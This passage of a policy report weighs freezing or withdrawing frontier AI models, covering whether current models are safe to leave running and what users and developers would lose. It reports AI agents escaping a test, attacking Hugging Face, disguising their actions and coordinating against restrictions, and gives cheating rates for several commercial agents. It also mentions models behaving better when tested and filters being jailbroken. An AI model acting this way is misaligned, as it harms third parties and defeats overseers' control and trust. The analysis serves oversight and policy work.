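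The law would also have to specify which tests count and how large a rise in the score is a breach. Scores vary from run to run, and a developer may raise them by finding a better way to prompt its model, with no intent to evade the law. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue against relying on tests of ability as the main trigger for a pause, because no test covers dangers that nobody has thought of, but they would use broad tests to adjust limits on computation over time. The same approach would suit a freeze, which would rely mainly on fixed limits on weights, retraining and capacity, and use regular tests to check whether those limits were still tight enough.

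Open-weight models would fall outside most of these rules, since their owners keep no billing records for inspectors to read. For hosted models, the hardest decision comes when a test shows that better scaffolding has made an unchanged model more capable. The developer has made no change that it could undo, and customers worldwide may already have the new software. The regulator could lower the cap on tokens or copies, but if that didn't restore the old level of capability, the only remaining option would be to take the model out of service.

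## Whether the models now in use are safe to leave running

A freeze that worked perfectly would still leave existing models as dangerous as they are now. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much today's models can help with forbidden AI research, how much they help criminals attack computers or make biological weapons, and how often they disobey the people who run them. All three vary a lot between models.

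### Research under a ban

If a model can help design better AI, leaving it in service allows some of the banned work to continue. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that progress had roughly doubled relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

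That figure is rough. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main estimate from Anthropic's combined benchmark index as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 if other laboratories' models are included.

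It is also unclear how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it, but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Tadepalli models the rate of progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research computing power. On this formula, AI that tripled a laboratory's effective labour would speed up progress about 1.8 times if computing power stayed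 the same. A government could cancel that gain by cutting the laboratory's research computing power to about a quarter of its previous level.

Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours limits on computing power for research. Such limits would fit well with a freeze because customers could keep their models. But the formula may fail at extremes. It implies that enough AI labour can make up for almost any shortage of chips, and nobody knows whether that is true.

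Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No category reached full autonomy.

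Claude therefore graded its own contribution, which is a reason for caution. A quarter of the tasks also may not produce a quarter of the progress, since choosing what to study may matter more than a hundred routine experiments. But the rise since February is too large to be explained by generous grading, unless the grading also became much more generous in six months.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by contrast, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI has automated some parts of the work. Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment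 for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true if AI speeds up many steps while people still limit the pace of others. Google also has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and ambitious in an interview. The difference between Google and Anthropic could also be real, since they may use their models differently.

Anthropic's strongest models probably meet, or will soon meet, MIRI's condition for controlling inference, which is that a model can substantially automate AI development. METR found that AI had not yet carried out a major, high-impact training task by itself, so the models are some way from replacing researchers, but the condition doesn't require that. A ban depends partly on algorithms improving slowly. If AI doubled the pace that MIRI assumes, the computation needed for a given capability would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold. METR measured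 test scores rather than algorithms, so this is only an illustration of how quickly a limit on training could become useless.

A supporter of a freeze can reply that the ban would end most AI research, and that doubling a small amount of illegal research still leaves a small amount. The reply is good as long as governments can find most of the laboratories. It is weaker if the developers themselves break the rules, because they have the most chips and the best researchers, and would have their own models to help.

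A ban could forbid using existing models for AI development rather than forbid the models themselves, so a company that uses one to check contracts could continue. Filters would have trouble enforcing this rule, because a request to fix some code may look the same whether it comes from a bank or a secret AI project. Developers could also bypass their own filters, so inspectors would have to watch what developers did with their own models.

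### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests and GLM 5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox show that current models help attackers. The defenders who protested against the June order think the models help defenders more than attackers, and a freeze would strengthen their case. Each new model may now find flaws that the last one missed, so software companies have to keep making repairs. If models stopped improving, a company could run the best permitted model over its code and fix the flaws it found, as Mozilla did with Firefox. An attacker with the same model would then find far fewer flaws.

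This argument works best for companies that can send fixes to their users within days. It works badly for a hospital with an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates, because attackers could keep using the frozen model against the scanner for years. With better scaffolding, the frozen model would also find new flaws, though probably more slowly than new models do now.

Developers can favour defenders by restricting who gets the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. For hacking, a freeze with limits like these looks better than a general withdrawal. But such a freeze depends on the filters in the public version, and Amazon's researchers got past the filters in Fable within days of its release.

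Biological weapons are a harder problem for supporters of a freeze, because the human body can't be patched like software. Vaccines take months to develop and distribute, and one successful attack could kill a very large number of people. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons.

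A laboratory trial that summer found that AI helped less than this might suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either AI models or the internet alone for tasks that modelled part of the work of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and the models it tested are now old. Repeating it with the models of late 2026 would be far more useful to lawmakers than another written biology exam. If beginners did much better with a particular model, and testers could reliably get past its filters, there would be a strong case for withdrawing that model even if other companies' models stayed on sale.

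### Models that act against instructions

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200. Many produced messages acknowledging that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and most of those agents continued anyway. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI's staff, and none did.

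The agents also disguised their actions, and some sacrificed themselves to help the others, according to Defense One (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR, who co-led an outside investigation, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents behaving in unintended ways. It is the best evidence so far that many copies of a model can coordinate against their developer's restrictions without any person telling them to. It doesn't show that the models on sale would do the same, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

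Commercial models break rules in tests, but at very different rates. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that measured how often AI agents cheat on their tasks.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
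| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Neither a developer's reputation nor a model's strength is a good guide to how often the model cheats. OpenAI had the worst known incident of the year and also the public model that cheated least. One of the two Google models in the table cheated nearly eight times as often as the other. Databricks planned to move its Gemini 3.6 Flash customers automatically in November to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest cheating rate in the table.

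A model that cheats often may be only a nuisance if it is too weak to do anything worse than fake a test result. A low rate still leaves some risk, because a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's, and one of those cases might involve something important. Twenty-five scenarios are also too few to cover the ways businesses use agents, and models may behave better when they can tell they are in a test.

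Monitoring can catch some of what tests miss. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its internal agents in August 2026, and its live monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts each week for further checks, and human reviewers see the 50 or so most urgent. A developer can therefore watch its agents on a large scale, but these figures don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

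METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some outside support for leaving current models in use. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. This is an informed opinion from people with unusual access, but it covers only one developer at one date, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

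### Models that nobody can buy

A rule that covered only products would miss models like the July prototype, which had no customers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, and that they run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. That figure is a loose guess, but developers can certainly give their own agents far more computing power than most customers could afford.

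The gap also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace with one jump, when Mythos arrived. Including the unreleased models makes the acceleration clear. A regulator who tested only products would therefore underestimate how much the industry was speeding up.

Several proposals would either fail to cover internal models or protect them. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only high-earning commercial services, which excludes prototypes. The MIRI draft lets people keep running models that predate the agreement, and on a plain reading that includes prototypes. OpenAI could keep the July model, and perhaps even sell it after the ban began. The Sanders-Casar bill handles internal models better because it counts a company's internal use as deployment.

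A freeze could close this gap by letting only models that were on public sale before a set date stay in use, and by requiring developers to register and store all others. Customers would lose nothing, since they never had access to the stored models. Developers would reasonably object that they need strong internal models to find flaws in weaker ones or to monitor their agents. The law could allow such work under outside supervision, as long as the supervisors could see what the models were doing.

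### Choosing which models to spare

A cut-off by date is the easiest to enforce because release dates are public. But it would exempt even models released the day before. If lawmakers had set the date at 10 June 2026, Fable 5 would have qualified after one day on sale, before the government acted on Amazon's jailbreak. A date announced in advance would also encourage developers to release unfinished models in time to qualify. Lawmakers could prevent this by choosing a date that had already passed, perhaps by several months, which would also give outsiders some time to test the models before the law protected them.

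A cut-off by capability addresses the danger more directly and can cover internal models, but capability is hard to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on skills relevant to AI research and found that those skills were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. A limit set just above today's best scores could also withdraw no models at first, and scaffolding could then raise several above it.

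Anthropic's experience shows how developers and evaluators might argue over such a limit. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, usually measured by whether progress has doubled. In August it publicly described the effect as large "but not yet by a factor of 2," according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The company was less certain in the private version of the report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR thought the July models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models. If a legal withdrawal had depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2, the company would have had a strong reason to contest the figure.

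A cut-off based on safety record would separate Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which neither of the other rules is designed to do. It would also reward developers for making their models behave better. But a new model has no record, and a long clean record may mean only that nobody was looking carefully. OpenAI was slow to notice even the July attack. If the records relied on developers' own reports, the rule would also penalize honest developers, unless the penalty for hiding an incident were heavier than the penalty for having one.

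The best rule probably uses all three. Only models that existed by a date in the recent past would be eligible to stay, so nobody could add new ones. Capability tests would determine how much scrutiny each model needed. A weak model that cheats on office tasks might need only a warning to customers, while the developer of a strong model would have to show that its filters worked, that its agents followed instructions, and that the developer could detect and stop any that did not.

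Some findings would justify withdrawing particular models while freezing the rest. The clearest would be that a model could run an AI research programme with little supervision, especially if inspectors couldn't prevent its developer from using it that way. A trial showing that a model gave beginners substantial help with biological weapons would also be a strong reason for withdrawal if the model's safeguards kept failing. So would repeated attempts to escape or deceive monitors outside a test, if the model was capable enough to succeed. But if every leading model had the same ability, it wouldn't make sense to withdraw only the one tested first.

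Evidence for a freeze would need to be just as specific. Outside testers would have to examine each model with its filters removed and the best scaffolding available, because that is roughly what a determined attacker or a dishonest developer would have. They would also need the kind of material that Anthropic redacted in November. The company could show its trade secrets to a regulator in confidence, without revealing them to competitors, and the regulator could treat a refusal as a reason to withdraw the model.

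## What users and businesses would lose

When the June order took Fable 5 offline, its customers still had older Claude models and could buy from OpenAI. A law that withdrew every frontier model would also remove rival products, and perhaps the older versions, depending on which models it covered. Users would have only weaker models, conventional software and human work. Their losses would depend mostly on how fast they could go back to these.

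### Use and dependence

Survey estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used it from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, a trade publication, put the share at just over 21% in the second quarter, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December that it had reached a quarter of businesses. But *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey, found that 89% worked for organisations that regularly used AI.

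Most of the gap probably comes from who answered. The Census Bureau samples all kinds of employers, most of them small, while about a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, but those firms had 32% of the employees. Older Census figures are lower partly because the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

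Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of American employees used AI daily in August 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but no more than 17% in seven of the ten industries.

These figures measure use, and use is a poor guide to dependence. Someone who has a chatbot polish e-mails every day would barely miss it, while a company that uses a model once a month to close its accounts might be stuck without it. Most firms seem to depend on AI only lightly. In the Census data, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. In a Gallup survey in May, only 14% of employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Software engineers are more dependent than most. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026),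 a majority of those surveyed reported habitual use often or very often, though they mainly valued the models for getting through routine work faster.

Some products, like the contract checker, send requests to a model through an API whenever they run, and they stop working when the API is shut down. Agents also stop, because they call a model at every step of a task. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from large companies said their organisations were using agents at scale in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

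Other programs are ordinary code that a model helped to write, and they would keep running after a withdrawal. About a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. In healthcare the figure was 39%, though only 47 people from that industry answered. These organisations might struggle to repair their programs, because they have no supplier to call and may have no staff who know how the code works.

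### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The closest precedent for a national withdrawal is Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023. On 31 March the data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI cut off Italian users the same day. It restored the service on 28 April after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training. Because the ban came without warning and applied to one country, economists could compare Italians with their neighbours before and after it.

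*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, before and after Italy lost access to ChatGPT in 2023. Over the first four working days, Italians' output stayed about the same relative to that of users in Austria, France and Spain, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to publish any work in the first two days, perhaps because they were no longer spending time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

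In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including the whole ban. They found that Italian developers' output, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposals to add code, fell by 6.4%. Developers also took up new programming languages less often. Less experienced developers lost the most output, the opposite of the earlier result.

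The longer study is a better guide to a lasting withdrawal, because four days is very short for software work and the benefit to beginners that Kreitmeir and Raschky measured was already shrinking after the second day. Both studies measure GitHub activity, though, and a developer who saves fewer changes may still be producing as much of value.

Italians also had ways round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Google searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. The 6.4% is therefore roughly what developers lost when one popular tool became harder to reach. ChatGPT was far less useful for programming in 2023 than today's models are, so losing all of them would probably hurt developers much more.

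Italy's ban on ChatGPT seems to have hurt the share prices of some companies. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares in Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist fell about 9% behind those of less exposed companies, and the gap was largest for small, young firms. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

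One month without a chatbot can't explain a 9% loss, because a share price reflects many years of expected profit. The gap also hadn't closed two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have begun to worry about stricter rules in future. If so, share prices could move as soon as a government seriously proposed a permanent withdrawal, long before any customer lost service. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), by the same researchers, found that financial analysts in Italy published fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

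### Outages and a week without AI

More recent evidence comes from *AIDA*, in which Wenbin Wu (2026) collected records of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. Disruptions to developers' services that lasted between an hour and a day totalled about 838 hours for Anthropic and about 887 for OpenAI. That is roughly one hour in twenty for each company, though often only part of the service failed. Businesses that rely on a single provider already need some way to cope with outages of several hours.

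Wu then looked at about 9,000 accounts that trade automatically on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell by about a third. Some of the delayed work seems to have appeared on the third day afterwards, but releases over the four days were still down by about 15%, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 31%. Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate.

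These traders need AI to write their software but not to run it, because a language model takes seconds to answer and a winning trade takes milliseconds. If the models were withdrawn, the traders would stay in business, but their programs would slowly go out of date. A product that sends every customer's question to a model would stop working immediately.

Investors also seem to use AI during the working day. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study of eight ChatGPT outages in 2023, during which trading in American shares fell by about 10%, starting roughly half an hour after each outage began. Another account from SMU, the Singapore university where the researchers work, gives the fall as about 6%. But postponing a trade for two hours does society very little harm.

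An outage ends within hours, so people can wait. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, to go without language models for four working days. Participants put tasks off until the study was over, accepted rougher writing and found web searches surprisingly tiring. One, a private English teacher, described rearranging schedules or working overtime. Several also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

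The study was a mild test because participants gave up AI for only four days and knew when they would get it back. It may also have missed people when they needed AI most, since one student said they wouldn't have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. However, Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues which found that customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept most of their extra speed during outages. That is encouraging for a call centre with experienced staff, but less so for the junior developer in the Korean study who admitted they couldn't catch a bug.

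### How large the total might be

In the United States, 16% of employees use AI daily at work. If they all became 6.4% less productive, like the Italian developers, and nobody else was affected, total output would fall by roughly 1%. Bonabi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which developers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. If daily users in every occupation had gained that much and lost it again, output would fall by about 3%. The 3% estimate is surely too high for most office work, but the 1% estimate may be too low for today's models.

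In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The McKinsey survey gives some support to this view. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. A gain of 1% would fit Furman's description, because it would be hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

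Supporters of withdrawal can fairly cite Furman's judgement, but it doesn't establish how much users and businesses would lose. Companies that lost AI next month wouldn't return to the way they worked in 2022. Some have since cut staff, dropped other software or promised customers faster service, so at first they could lose more than they had gained from AI. National output figures also leave out most of what people get from a free chatbot, such as help with a child's homework or with a letter from a landlord.

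Furman separately estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. A general withdrawal would end much of that spending. A freeze would end some of it, because companies are building data centres partly for models the law would forbid.

### The fight over GPT-4o

Average losses also understate how much some people care about a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After protests, it restored the model for paying users within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from that week under the hashtag #Keep4o. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a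 huge blow".

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

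The protest continued despite two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Yiwen Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August and March. Posting rose quickly after the announcement and peaked around the retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Only about 2% of all posts with readable content were mainly about finding an alternative.

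People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, and Lai's sample came from just 381 accounts. Still, a small and determined group got a large company to reverse its decision in August, even though the company was offering them a newer model for the same subscription. A government that withdrew every frontier model would worry less about losing subscribers, but it would have nothing comparable to offer and would hear from attached users of all the models at once.

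### Where a sudden loss could do harm

For most users, losing AI would mean slower or worse work. In a few places it could put people in danger, particularly where an organisation no longer employs staff who can do the job without it.

The loss would be clearest in computer security, because attackers wouldn't obey the law. If frontier models were withdrawn, defenders such as Mozilla would lose them, but criminals could still attack with open-weight models they had already downloaded. Defenders could download the same models, but a bank or a hospital might hesitate to break the law to protect itself.

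The danger of withdrawing a model from a hospital depends on what the model does there. Doctors who dictate notes to a model can go back to typing them, though they would work longer days. But if a model sorts referrals by urgency and the hospital has reassigned the nurses who used to do this, a sudden shutdown could leave urgent cases unsorted among the rest. A benefits office that uses a model to read applications would face a similar backlog, and applicants could go without payments for weeks.

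The American government recognised this problem only after the fact, in June, when it let selected companies and federal agencies use Mythos again before everyone else. Officials had to improvise what was in effect an exemption for essential users. A law could instead require hospitals, utilities and public agencies to report in advance which of their services rely on a frontier model and how they would manage without it.

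### Notice, deadlines and exemptions

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is a small example of a staged phase-out in which the customers whose work would be hardest to move got the most time. Ordinary users lost the model in February. Business and education customers could keep using it inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the January announcement made no change to the API. OpenAI also lets organisations switch some older models back on for a limited time while they adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

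The contract-checking company can illustrate what time is worth, though all the numbers here are invented. Suppose it checks 3,000 contracts a month at $100 each. With the model's help, a lawyer needs 20 minutes per contract, so the company needs eight lawyers, each working 125 hours a month. Without the model, each contract takes two hours. Conventional software that finds standard clauses could cut this to one hour, but would take nine months to build. The company can hire four lawyers a month, at $10,000 a month each, and will need 24 in total once the software is ready.

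| | 30 days' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts checked in the first eight months without the model | 10,500 of 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Revenue lost in those months | $1.35 million | None |
| Lawyers needed in the end | 24 | 24 |
| Extra staff cost per contract in the end | $53 | $53 |

With 30 days' notice, the company starts the first month after the deadline with twelve lawyers, who can check only 750 contracts. By the time the new software is ready, the company has lost four and a half months' worth of normal revenue and may not survive. With a year's notice, it loses no contracts and can lawfully use the frontier model to help write the replacement software. In both cases, doing without the model permanently adds $53 to the cost of each contract.

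The company saves the $1.35 million only if it believes the deadline and starts work soon after the announcement. If it expects a postponement and does nothing, it will have the same problem a year later, and so will thousands of other businesses that did the same. They will all ask for an extension. Lawmakers could make the deadline more believable by cutting the permitted number of requests every month, so that each customer has to replace some of its use early. They could also close the model to new customers on the first day.

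A long phase-out also carries safety risks. If the law is meant to remove a dangerous model, the danger lasts eleven months longer under the later deadline. Customers could use the time to save millions of answers and later train another model on them, and anyone could download open-weight models before the law made that harder. The developer could run its strongest models at full capacity on AI research until the last day. The law could prevent some of this by banning that research immediately and giving the extra time only to outside customers with ordinary uses. The case for a long phase-out is therefore much stronger when the concern is what a model might become than when the model can already help someone make a biological weapon.

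Exemptions for essential uses would avoid the worst harm with smaller drawbacks, provided that they stayed few. Almost any business can describe its work as essential, and a large one can hire lawyers to argue the case. An exemption should probably cover a task, such as sorting urgent referrals, rather than a whole hospital or industry. It should also expire after a year unless the user can show what it has done to find a replacement. Even then, somebody would have to keep the model's weights loaded on networked chips, where a thief could steal them or an insider misuse them. If only a few hundred organisations qualified, a government could run the model for them in one guarded data centre.

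### What a freeze would cost

A freeze would spare users nearly all of these losses, but they would go without the better models that developers would otherwise have built. Those models might have found new drugs or made good legal advice cheap, and nobody can say how much they would have been worth. This loss comes from the ban on stronger models, so users would also bear it under a withdrawal.

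Businesses might lose fairly little in the first years of a freeze, because many have barely learned to use the models they have. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, only 44% of respondents said their organisations were using AI at scale. A company could keep improving for some time by reorganising its work around an unchanging model, and it would not have to test its products against a new version every year.

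Frozen models would become outdated. A model trained in 2026 would have no training on the new laws, medicines or programming tools of 2030. Its owner could give it access to recent documents, which works well for a new statute but less well for a new way of programming, where the model needs practice more than facts. Retraining could help, but a strict limit on it might not allow a full update. Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped developers learn most when a programming language was complex, poorly documented or changing quickly. A frozen model would therefore become less useful for some of the work where it now helps developers most.

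As the models age, people should lose less if they are withdrawn. But users could also come to depend on them more during a freeze. Businesses now hesitate to build too much on a model that its developer will probably retire within about a year. They would have far less reason to hesitate if the law kept the best available model the same for a decade. Lawmakers who intend a freeze to end in withdrawal would do better to announce the date at the start, before hospitals and banks spend another ten years organizing their work around the models.

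## What developers earn from existing models and how they would lobby

A business that relies on a frozen model keeps paying the model's developer. One argument for withdrawal is that this money would fund lobbying that ends the ban. Part of that argument can be tested using the accounts Anthropic published before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

### What the models earn

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This was slightly more than the press had reported in October. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the previous quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

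| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and charges for charitable donations. The company blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power it had to rent at short notice, and on $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations.

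Usage-based payments made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and subscriptions made up the other 21%, according to the investment-research page Sacra's *Anthropic*. The 79% includes API sales and some extra charges to subscribers, so the API's share is probably a bit lower. About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over twelve months, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. Under a freeze, most of Anthropic's income would therefore come from businesses, many of which have built products on its models.

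The accounts don't separate the cost of inference from the cost of training, but computing and infrastructure took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, so inference must have cost less than that. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation, puts Anthropic's training costs for 2025 at $4.1 billion, nearly as much as its revenue that year. That figure may be wrong, but it shows roughly how much a developer could save by stopping training. Anthropic also keeps less of its revenue than the headline figure suggests. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price of Claude when a cloud company sells it, then records the cloud company's share as a sales cost.

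OpenAI has published much less. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relies on audited 2025 figures that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. They show that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. In July 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at about $100 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic accounted for $65 billion of that in the same month, which leaves roughly $35 billion for OpenAI.

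### Who pays for the next model

In 2026, Anthropic's customers paid for both running Claude and developing its successors. Over the first nine months, the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, even after training costs. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion. Investors still bear one large cost, because the company pays its staff partly in shares.

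OpenAI's sales covered about 38% of its costs in 2025, and investors had to cover the rest. The argument that current sales pay for future models was therefore mostly false of OpenAI last year, although it was true of Anthropic this year.

Anthropic will need to raise money from investors again to fund its plans. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) says that the company's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. In the November share sale, Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which raised $79 billion before fees, slightly more than the first year of those commitments.

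Investors paid that price because they expect better models. A ban would presumably stop them from investing more, except perhaps as a bet on repeal, but a freeze would let developers keep selling existing models. Developers could no longer lawfully spend that revenue on a stronger model, so they would have more left for dividends, price cuts or politics.

### Revenue and valuation once no better model can follow

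*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers moved to those models because they were better, and they would have no reason to move again if nothing better arrived. A freeze therefore need not destroy most of that revenue within six months. But Anthropic would lose the burst of growth that a new model brings, and would find it harder to charge extra for having the best model.

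Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, two and a half times the price of Opus 5.5. If a rival offered the same ability for less, many customers would leave, and most could do so quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's computing bills are fixed while its customers are free to leave. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra.

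How far prices fell under a freeze would depend on whether weaker developers could catch up. The MIRI draft's ceiling on new training runs would make catching up hard. A law that only forbade developers to exceed today's best model would let all the weaker developers match it. Prices would then fall towards the cost of running the models, leaving developers little profit to spend on lobbying.

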